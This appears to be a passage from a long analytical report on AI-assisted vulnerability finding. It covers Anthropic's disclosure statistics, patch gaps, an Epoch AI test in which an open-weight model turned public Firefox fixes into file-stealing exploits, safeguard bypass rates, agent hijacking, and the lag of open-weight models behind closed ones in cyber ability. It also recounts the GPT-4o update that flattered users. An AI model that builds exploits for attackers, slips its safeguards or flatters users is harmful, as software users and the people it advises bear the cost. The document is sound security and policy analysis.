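| of these, without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produces, before a person has looked at it. Six outside firms try to reproduce some of these candidates. By November they had confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, including bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms review the candidates that seem most serious first, so the 94% rate may not hold for the rest.

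Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had gone through outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and it warns that some of these may be false. The reports are therefore not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed findings, and more than 4,000 of those findings had not reached maintainers through the reviewed route. Some duplicated known bugs, but Anthropic says it has yet to report many real ones because it lacks the capacity.

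Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports and patched 629 findings. The dashboard describes patched findings as flaws for which maintainers have released fixes, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says only that a patch has "landed" since the report, which could mean that it is in the main branch but not yet in a release. Under either definition, a finding can count as patched before any user has installed the fix.

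### Why 629 out of 5,087 is not a success rate

In May, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divided the 97 patches by the 1,596 reports and called the result a remediation rate of roughly 6%. The same calculation gives 12% for November. These figures do not show that maintainers ignore most reports or that their response is improving.

Suppose a project receives ten reports a day and fixes each one exactly 60 days later. After 90 days it has received 900 reports and fixed the 300 that arrived in the first 30 days, so the ratio of fixed to received reports is 33%, even though every report will be fixed. If the number of daily reports doubles for the last 30 days, the ratio falls to 25%, although the maintainers fix each report as quickly as before.

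The number of reports also includes false alarms and bugs that maintainers have good reason to leave alone. The number of patches leaves out some that maintainers made without announcing them, since Anthropic has to find those on its own. A proper success rate would be the share of valid reports from one month that had a patch 90 days later.

By 2 November, maintainers had had more than five months to deal with the 1,596 reports that Anthropic sent before 22 May. Even if all 629 patches in the published totals were for those reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. This upper limit is rough, because Anthropic may have missed some patches and has since removed many duplicates from its totals. In May, the first reason Anthropic gave for the low number of patches was that the reports were recent, but that can no longer be the main reason. Its third reason was that the project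 was adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The growth of the backlog is more informative than the ratio. Between the two dates, reports rose by 3,491 and patches by 532, or about 21 reports and three patches a day.

### Criticism of the ledger

Outsiders can't check most of these figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that maintainers had patched almost nothing, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, but gave no evidence for this in the post.

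Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether they have changed. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the finding is real or important.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has compared the ledger with the dashboard. In June he found only 27 fixed entries, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. The details of ten findings were overdue under Anthropic's own 90-day rule. He estimated that the backlog would take 2.4 years to clear (Garrity 2026, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). After an update in August, the dashboard showed 421 patched findings and the ledger showed 202. Anthropic reveals a finding only when its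 disclosure period ends, which might explain part of the gap, but an outsider can't tell how much.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also doubts the high rate of confirmed findings, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But a withdrawn entry need not be a false alarm, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new hash. His stronger criticism is that, where both Claude and the maintainers had rated a flaw, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers may play down faults in their own code, but the outside firms had also confirmed only 62% of the serious ratings they checked in May. Anyone who prioritises their work by Claude's ratings will treat too much of it as urgent.

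Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, probably because another person or tool had found them first. This gives some support to the idea that many eyes find flaws in open code, but criminals can search the same code.

### Finding is no longer the bigger challenge

For well-known open-source projects, the assumption that now fails most often is that someone will act on a reported flaw. Heartbleed lasted because almost nobody competent was looking at the code. Today a model can do much of that inspection, and reports reach maintainers faster than they can deal with them. Torvalds's remark that finding a bug is the bigger challenge was probably right in the 1990s, but curl's experience and Anthropic's backlog both suggest that dealing with the reports is now harder.

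Competence is still scarce too, but the shortage is now of people who can judge whether suspicious code matters. Models are good at spotting such code but worse at making that judgement, so people have to make it, first at the security firms and then again at the project. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that six researchers, writing for a policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, argue that the quality of AI-written contributions may improve but a person will still have to assess them all.

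Outsiders may still not be inspecting small projects. Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects, while PyPI alone hosts hundreds of thousands of packages. The council's gateway and inference server depend on many little-known packages. Scanning one has become cheap, but somebody still has to choose to do it, and the package may have one maintainer or none.

A closed vendor can patch its code more easily, if it wants to. Anthropic says its corporate customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code and did not have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. It doesn't say how many vulnerabilities the customers found or how serious these were, so there is no patch rate to compare with the 97 open-source patches.

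Open-source maintainers will soon have less time to patch the flaws Anthropic reports to them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing details of serious flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, instead of 90 for both, starting with flaws reported from January 2027. Anthropic also promises to send reports only as fast as maintainers can absorb them. More than 4,000 reports are still waiting for a patch, so keeping that promise would mean sending far fewer.

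## When a public fix reveals the flaw

Even a prompt fix can put users at risk. Most open projects develop in public, so anyone watching the repository can see a security fix before users can install it, work out which flaw it removes and attack machines that still have the flaw. Engineers use the term "patch gap" for the time from when a fix becomes visible until it is installed on users' machines. The risk of attack during this gap is the most serious objection to repairing software in the open.

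AI has given attackers many more fixes to study. Since February, Mozilla has used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to search Firefox for flaws, and has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, according to Antipov's *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (2026). Two consecutive versions of Chrome fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

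### From private report to installed update

| Step | What outsiders can see in an open project | What outsiders can see in a closed program that customers install | Which reveals more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | Neither |
| Fix added to the main code | The changed lines, and often a test for the old fault | Nothing | Open |
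| Test build | The source and the compiled program | The compiled program, if the vendor offers public test versions | Open |
| Release | The source, the compiled program and usually an advisory | The compiled program and usually an advisory | Open, by a shrinking margin |
| Installation | Everything above, while some users still run the old version | The compiled program and advisory, while some users still run the old version | As at release |

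Mozilla tries to make its fixes inconspicuous by describing them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). But the changed lines are still public, and a model can read them. Regression tests, which check that an old fault has not come back, reveal even more because they often show how to trigger the fault.

Once a release is out, users of open and closed programs are in a similar position, because attackers can compare the old and new compiled files. Xiao and colleagues showed on Windows that a leading model can build exploits this way. The extra risk from open development therefore falls mainly between the public fix and the release. Users of a hosted service face neither risk from the vendor's own code, since they never receive a copy of it.

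Google says fixes in Chrome's main code typically take weeks to reach ordinary users, so its engineers copy the serious ones into the version about to ship. This delay, known as the patch gap, was once 35 days, and fortnightly updates cut it to 15, according to BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security*.

### Six Firefox releases

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested whether an open-weight model could attack Firefox using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* describes their tests with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

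The model received a version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information public on the day that version was released. According to KIberblick, it started with a single instruction to look for fixes missing from the release, then worked without further help. It had to identify which changes affected security, choose which flaws to use and build a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

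GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took about 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The Firefox project as a whole cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would therefore probably spend more than $1,000 on the first exploit, but could reuse the setup for later ones.

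In the most recent versions, the flaw revealed by a published fix gave the model some control inside the browser, but Firefox's other defences still kept it away from the file. To get past them, the model used a second, unpublished flaw, which it found again in every attempt. The researchers reported this second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect similar attacks to be at least substantially harder now, but have not established whether any would still work.

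The second flaw complicates the case against public fixes because it was a zero-day, which no disclosure policy could have hidden. If Mozilla had kept its fixes private until release, GLM-5.3 would have lost only the first half of these attacks. The six successes cover three main releases and one small update to each, all within 40 days. These versions shared most of their code, so the successes are not fully independent.

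No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, interrupted the work, although the researchers had described the task to the model as a security exercise. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but Epoch's experience is consistent with their findings.

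### Why the attacks on Chrome failed

Similar attacks on Chrome produced no comparable exploit, even after about $100,000 of computing. Chrome's developers also work in public, on the open-source project Chromium, and their fixes are visible before they ship. Openness therefore can't explain the difference between the two browsers.

Chrome's protection against memory errors may have helped. At least one of the Firefox attacks started from a memory bug, and Google has spent years making such bugs harder to exploit. For example, Chrome uses MiraclePtr, which guards against a program using memory it has already released. Google says that 97% of Chrome's own code now compiles without triggering strict warnings about unsafe memory handling, but it is assessing its own product, and most of the code is still in C++, which allows such errors.

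GLM-5.3 may also have lacked a second flaw to combine with the one revealed by a fix. In early 2026 Google's AI tools found a 13-year-old bug that would have let an attacker with partial control of Chrome trick it into reading local files, which is what the Firefox attacks needed. If Google's searches had removed most bugs of this kind, the model could have used a published fix to gain partial control but gone no further. A third possibility is that Google ships serious fixes so quickly that fewer useful ones are public before users receive them, though Firefox was also releasing updates about once a week.

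The failure may reflect the limits of the experiment more than the strength of Chrome's defences. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and they name Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were then about to be released, as a candidate. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give a model the same number of unreleased fixes for each browser, along with a known second flaw in each. If the model still failed against Chrome, the browser's memory protections would be the most likely reason. Until such a test is run, the result is weak evidence that Chrome is safer, and it is no evidence that Chrome's patch gap is harmless.

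### What a weekly release leaves exposed

The exposure measure from earlier shows how much a faster release schedule helps. Suppose a project releases every c hours, a fix becomes public at a random moment in that cycle, and the fix ships in the next release. An attacker has a working exploit a hours after the fix becomes public. If a is smaller than c, a user who installs each release immediately is exposed for an average of

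(c − a)² / 2c hours.

With weekly releases, c is 168 hours. If the exploit takes 48 hours, the average exposure is 120² / 336, or about 43 hours. The table applies the same assumptions to other schedules and adds a user who takes three days to install each release.

| Release schedule | Installs at once, 12-hour exploit | Installs at once, 48-hour exploit | Installs after 3 days, 12-hour exploit | Installs after 3 days, 48-hour exploit |
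|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks | 156 | 123 | 228 | 192 |
| Every week | 72 | 43 | 144 | 108 |
| Twice a week | 31 | 8 | 102 | 66 |
| Fix kept private until release | 0 | 0 | 60 | 24 |

*Average hours of exposure*

A weekly release schedule is thus too slow to protect even people who update immediately, if attackers work as fast as GLM-5.3 did. Releasing twice a week would cut exposure by roughly 35 to 42 hours for both kinds of user, but those who update more slowly would still be exposed for 66 hours or more. Keeping the fix private until release removes the wait between the fix becoming public and its release, though the last row assumes that attackers can read a compiled update as quickly as source code.

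The figures are averages and leave some things out. Browser makers need several days to test a release, so a fix that becomes public the day before a release may have to wait for the next one. But many fixes will never yield a usable exploit.

Public development matters much less for an organisation that updates slowly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Under weekly releases, a business that takes exactly two weeks to update is exposed for 372 to 408 hours, and only 84 of those hours, about a fifth, arise because the fix was public before the release. KIberblick reports that Epoch's researchers worry most about phones and routers, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

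### When a hint is enough

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, argues that AI agents have made disclosure embargoes ineffective. He cites a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers, that could let visitors read files a site did not mean to publish.

Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, says he published the proposed fix so that more people could check it. Within about ten minutes, someone was sending his website requests that matched the flaw. The maintainers received the report on 11 August 2026, published the fix on 14 August and released it on 20 August, according to a timeline hosted by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. Attackers could therefore read the fix for six days before users had a release containing it. Automated scanners constantly try requests of this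 type on websites, so the timing may be a coincidence, although Madhavapeddy says the pattern was exact.

He also gave his own AI agents only a rough idea of the problem. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and he had a working exploit for a local server in under a minute. He concludes that a mailing-list question or an odd change in a forgotten branch could be enough to show an attacker's agent where to search.

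In one experiment he cites, an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions and only 7% without them. The descriptions evidently helped, but the 7% also shows that secrecy worked well against that older model. He also cites an estimate that attackers now exploit flaws seven days before the patch on average, compared with about 63 days after it in 2018–19. Attackers can't learn of a flaw from a patch that doesn't exist yet, so this estimate is weak evidence about the patch gap.

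The cohttp case suggests that projects can no longer rely on the once common compromise of keeping the report private but discussing the fix in public without drawing attention to it. The Linux kernel had the same problem in May. In *vulnerability embargos are dead*, jericho (2026) reports that a researcher noticed a public fix for a flaw called Dirty Frag and published his own account while the flaw was still under embargo. The cohttp case doesn't show that a full embargo would have failed, though, because Madhavapeddy himself ended the secrecy by publishing the fix.

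Valsorda (2026), who formerly led security for the Go programming language, makes a different case against embargoes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, arguing that attackers don't need a leak because they can ask their own models to find the flaw. In a message archived by Openwall (2026), Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for large open-source projects, describes being tempted to assume that others can easily find any flaw that a researcher found with a language model. Epoch's experiment gives this some support, because GLM-5.3 kept finding the same unpublished Firefox flaw. But that was one model repeating one task, and nobody knows how often different models would find the same flaw.

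Embargoes still give defenders time to prepare. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research*, describes how the security company Semgrep used advance notice of a serious flaw to add detection to its product and draft warnings for customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue, who works for Semgrep, was angry about losing those hours, which suggests they were useful.

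A common compromise has been the 90-day disclosure deadline that Google's Project Zero popularised. It rests partly on the assumption that whoever reports a flaw is probably the only person who has found it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports the security expert Himanshu Anand's view that this no longer holds. If he is right, a shorter deadline limits how long attackers can know about a flaw while users don't, but it also gives maintainers less time to fix it.

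Anthropic allows for both problems in the 30- and 45-day targets it will apply from January. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. The target is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. After a patch appears, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to update. That wait may slow attackers who need a detailed explanation, but it offers little protection from an attacker with a model like GLM-5.3, which needed at most two days to work from the fix itself.

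### Fixes that miss the release

Frequent releases don't help if they leave out the fix. Many users stay on older versions of a program, so projects maintain several stable branches (older lines of the code that still receive corrections) and copy security fixes to each, as *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) describes. When maintainers forget to copy a fix to a branch, they leave a backport gap, and people may have stopped working on the flaw because the project appears to have fixed it.

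Roi Nisimi of Orca Security, which sells security software, told Bressers that his automated search has produced results "in the thousands", some of them serious and in well-known projects. He didn't say how many the maintainers had confirmed. Fixes whose descriptions included a security advisory number were the easiest to find, and attackers can also search for those numbers.

Nisimi thinks the maintainers usually know they are fixing a security flaw. Copying the fix to other versions is often manual, because only the maintainers know which ones they still support, and small teams tend to spend their time on features. Some projects have a label that should trigger an automatic copy, but nobody applies it or the automation fails. A closed vendor can also fail to copy a fix, though outsiders would have a harder time finding the gap. In an open project, outsiders who find it can also tell the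 maintainers or copy the fix into their own version.

### What each remedy costs

Ament and colleagues recommend that projects keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. Mozilla partly does this by again withholding its regression tests until release. A private fix branch, a temporary copy of the code that only trusted people can see, would hide the fix as well. The project loses little openness in the long run, since it can publish everything on release day. Until then, however, outsiders can't inspect the fix, and Madhavapeddy published his so that others could inspect it. Without that inspection, an incomplete fix could reach users and reveal the flaw at the same time.

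Fixing flaws in private is also exhausting for small projects. The main complaints in *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026) are that maintainers can't run their usual public tests, can't ask the community for a review and have to remember who knows about which flaw. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, said on Hacker News that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month (Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). Curl handles low- and medium-severity flaws in public, which is sensible under such pressure because it limits secrecy to the flaws most likely to do damage.

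Projects can release fixes faster without becoming less open. In May Mozilla announced weekly scheduled updates for Firefox, though it can still skip a week. Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, gave one reason as "Fixes waiting weeks to ship despite being ready". In September Mozilla halved the interval between major releases to two weeks, according to it-daily's *Transition in September 2026*. Google releases weekly security updates for Chrome and in July was "piloting a shift to two security releases per week". Both companies can pay people to test at this pace, but most volunteer projects can't.

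Staggering the fixes has fewer drawbacks. An attacker usually needs one flaw to run code inside a browser and another to escape the sandbox, so publishing fixes for both at once can reveal a complete attack. Mozilla plans to release fixes for different layers of defence at different times, according to Antipov, but has not said when it will start. The code stays public, although Mozilla will have to coordinate several development processes and wants to avoid delaying repairs. The plan would not have stopped GLM-5.3 from using the unpublished second flaw, but attackers would have to find more of the flaws they need themselves.

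Automatic updates shorten the time between a fix's release and its installation, for open and closed programs alike. Chrome has downloaded updates silently since 2008, but they take effect only after a restart. On Macs, Chrome now restarts itself when an update is waiting and no windows are open, and Google is developing a way to replace most of the running program without a restart. Madhavapeddy points out that the maintainers of a library such as cohttp can't push updates this way, because they don't control the programs that include it.

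Users who accept updates automatically give up the chance to inspect them first, and many received the malicious versions of LiteLLM this way in March. PyPI's advice to delay ordinary updates but not security fixes is a reasonable compromise if users can tell the two apart, which has become harder. The rclone maintainer says GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a CVE number, up from two or three days, so rclone has to ship security fixes marked "CVE-PENDING". A council that waits for the number before treating an update as urgent could leave its server exposed for most of a month after the fix is available.

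## Repairing a model when the fault is in its weights

When the council installs a corrected version of vLLM, new lines of code replace the faulty ones, but a model has no such lines to replace. Suppose the council's local model repeatedly gives employees a 30-day deadline for residents' appeals against housing decisions, when the correct deadline is 21 days. No single one of its billions of weights holds the wrong deadline, and the weights that produce it also help to produce thousands of correct answers.

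### Retraining, editing and filtering

Engineers usually repair a fault in the weights by training the model further. They give it examples of the right answer, and an algorithm adjusts many weights slightly to make that answer more likely. These adjustments also change other answers, and nobody chooses which ones. The engineers have to find those changes by testing, and they can test only a small share of the questions people will ask.

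Editing changes fewer weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat one layer of a model as a table of numbers W that turns an input vector k into an output vector Wk. Let k stand for the housing question and v for the output that would lead to the right deadline. In its simplest form, the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The new table gives exactly v for the housing question. For any other question q, the output moves by (v − Wk) multiplied by (k·q)/(k·k), which measures how much the two questions overlap. If k is (1, 0) and a question about parking appeals is (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6, so the parking answer shifts by 60% of the housing correction. The full method minimises the effect on typical inputs, but some inputs that resemble the edited one will still be affected.

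Without changing the weights, the council could add a filter at its gateway to block any answer that mentions a 30-day housing appeal, or put the right deadline in the system prompt. Either takes minutes and is easy to undo, but the fault remains and may reappear when someone phrases the question differently. Filters also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when commercial providers refused to analyse its attack logs.

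In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and the company's pre-release tests had not measured flattery. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, then restored the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It did not need to find the responsible weights because it still had a version without the fault.

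### Who can change which copies

Only OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o, and it could do so for everyone because every user was connected to its machines. Open weights change who can repair a model and for whom.

| Action | Closed hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the fault for all users at once | The vendor | Nobody |
| Correct it for one organisation | The vendor, though customers can add filters | Anyone with a copy, the skill and the hardware |
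| Keep an older version that worked better | Only while the vendor offers it | Anyone who saved a copy |
| Keep safeguards in place | The vendor | Nobody, if the person running the copy wants them gone |
| Withdraw the model | The vendor | Nobody |
| Notice misuse | The vendor, from its logs | Whoever runs the copy |

In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on topics that the Chinese government censors, and published the result as R1 1776. It needed no permission from DeepSeek. The retraining did not change existing copies of R1, however, and others can use the same freedom to stop a model from refusing to help with crime.

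Whether the lack of a recall matters depends on whom the fault harms. The council wants correct housing answers, so it will install better weights if it learns that someone has published them. But a criminal who runs a model without its safeguards will never install a version that restores them.

Some safeguards protect the person running the model, who therefore has a strong reason to keep them. One example is resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that the model carries them out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tried publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Attacks tailored to the model by an automated system were more successful, although GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American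 closed ones. The council would benefit from this resistance for as long as it used the model, without any action by Z.ai.

The anonymous essay *Open vs. Closed Weights* (EHO Musings, 2026) argues that the availability of a model's weights is a poor indicator of safety. In its informal equation, risk rises with a model's reasoning ability, tools, authority, connectivity, persistence and scale, and falls with containment, monitoring and policy enforcement. The weights determine only the reasoning ability. The equation is useful to the council, which can limit what its assistant can access. It is much less useful against attackers, who control every factor except reasoning ability, and the essay concedes that open weights have "zero revocability".

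### How far open models trail in cyber ability

The case for keeping capable models closed rests on the last three rows of the table. A vendor that discovers attackers using its closed model can tighten the safeguards, ban accounts or withdraw the model. If open-weight models were years behind closed ones, losing those options would matter little, because defenders would have had years to prepare for what an open model could do.

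Leading open-weight models lag the frontier by a matter of months on security tasks. The UK AI Security Institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need deep expertise. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

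AISI also ran the models on simulated networks. The one it describes in most detail has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model in this field even when it was new. AISI trusts these results less than those from the short tasks because it has fewer networks, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders to respond to an attack.

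AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. This estimate is probably slightly too high for the current lag, since the testers did not try to get the most out of the open models. The open models' lower price is a further concern. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

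Epoch AI, using its own index of cyber ability, reached a similar figure for a newer model. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general ability since January at four months. The two institutes ran different tests on different open models, so the newer figure doesn't show that the lag has grown again since the summer.

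AISI describes the four-to-seven-month lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before attackers have an open model that can find them. That is a short time, because after more than five months open-source maintainers had still not patched most of the flaws Anthropic reported in May.

### What testers found in GLM-5.3

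Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues, who published their own assessment for Anthropic twelve days later.

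Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance. On 100 harder tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had succeeded at none. One Anthropic researcher left GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. It found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files.

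Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, but government testers and independent firms have also found a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

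These results are less consistent than they first appear. If GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview, it was about four months behind, but Epoch AI's index puts the gap at six to seven months. The most likely reason is that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for the skill that ExploitBench measures, and that the model is weaker at the long, varied work of taking over a network. Its three successes and ten failures at complete intrusions are less worrying for defenders than the reverse would be. However, a model that can build exploits is still useful to a criminal who can carry out the rest of an intrusion.

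The safeguards on GLM-5.3 are weak, and anyone who runs the weights can remove them.

### What outsiders gain from the weights

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, which produced one of the fuller arguments for openness as a means to safety. Mozilla and Columbia University organised and paid for the meeting, and some participants worked for companies that publish open models.

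Outsiders who have a model's weights can study how it arrives at its answers. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of tools that break the internal activity of its open Gemma models into features that people can sometimes interpret, such as a pattern that appears when the text concerns a certain topic. François and colleagues also credit a related method, which steers a model by acting on its internal activity, with an 18% improvement on a test of truthfulness. Such research could eventually make weights easier to repair by giving engineers a better idea of where to intervene.

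Even partial access to a model helps. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and some measures of how reliably a safety filter works need such probabilities. Several commercial services return only the final answer, so outsiders can't calculate those measures.

A council that has tested one version of an open model can also keep running that version locally, while a hosted model may change without warning, as ChatGPT did in April 2025. But the council has to set up its own safeguards, since hosted models usually come with filters for harmful content and downloaded ones often don't.

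Defenders get the same ability as attackers. In July, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse the break-in. Z.ai released a scanning service called OpenVuln alongside GLM-5.3, and according to an article on traeai, an open model could give companies a cheaper way to search their code for hidden bugs. The benefit is greatest for organisations that closed vendors have not admitted to their vetted programmes. Cal.com, for example, cited its lack of access to Mythos as a reason for closing its code.

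François and colleagues quote a 2024 statement by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that most security specialists think open-source security tools help defenders more than they help attackers, who will often obtain such tools anyway. The precedent is reasonable, but it dates from before models could build exploits on their own, when a scanner still needed a skilled operator.

### Lambert's prediction and the October flaws

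On 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, a researcher and well-known advocate of open models, argued that little had changed. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert had seen no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert also wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. Security incidents would have increased, he argued, but the result would have looked more like "an acceleration than a step change in risk".

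A series of critical flaws followed later that month, which people began to call Black October. They included one in GitLab, which many companies use to store and build their code, and another called PHP2Shell. The Wall Street Journal reported that incident responders were under strain, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to his prediction in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*.

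He largely stood by it but admitted he was nervous. He expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than collapse. He thought the damage had so far hit organisations that run large digital products, while public infrastructure had kept working. He discounted the Binance theft because the cryptocurrency industry has always had such thefts.

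Lambert adds that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit does nothing until a victim visits the attacker's page. But most exploits also depend on other steps, including those that criminals have profited from for decades, so Lambert's point is a better reason not to panic than to think the risk is small.

His evidence has two larger weaknesses. The first is that we should expect few attributed attacks even if criminals are using GLM-5.3. Anthropic has logs of Claude's misuse and can report what happened, but when criminals run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, nobody else gets such a record, and people can seldom tell from an exploit which model wrote it. The absence of public cases after five weeks is therefore weak evidence, and weaker than it would be for a closed model.

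The other weakness is that Lambert infers the effects of an April leak from what happened in the autumn, after GLM-5.3 was released in August. By the time of that release, defenders in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months and had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues. If the release did little harm, this head start may be part of the reason. A leak in April would have given attackers the model before defenders had begun.

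The October flaws don't refute Lambert either, because defenders with better tools would disclose many more flaws even if attackers had gained nothing. It would count against him if investigators traced attacks on hospitals, power or water to open models, or if such attacks rose sharply soon after a release. Neither has happened in the record he reviews, but when he wrote, the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for only about two months, which is too short to settle the question.

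A Lawfare column argues that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing their own systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Both sides could accept that recommendation. However, a restriction that is certain to fail eventually can still be worth having if defenders use the extra time it gives them.

### Safeguards that survive release

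Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to make them less dangerous. The most direct method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no dangerous ability for an attacker to unlock.

The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. General progress had added 57.5 points to the score, about six times as many as the filter removed.

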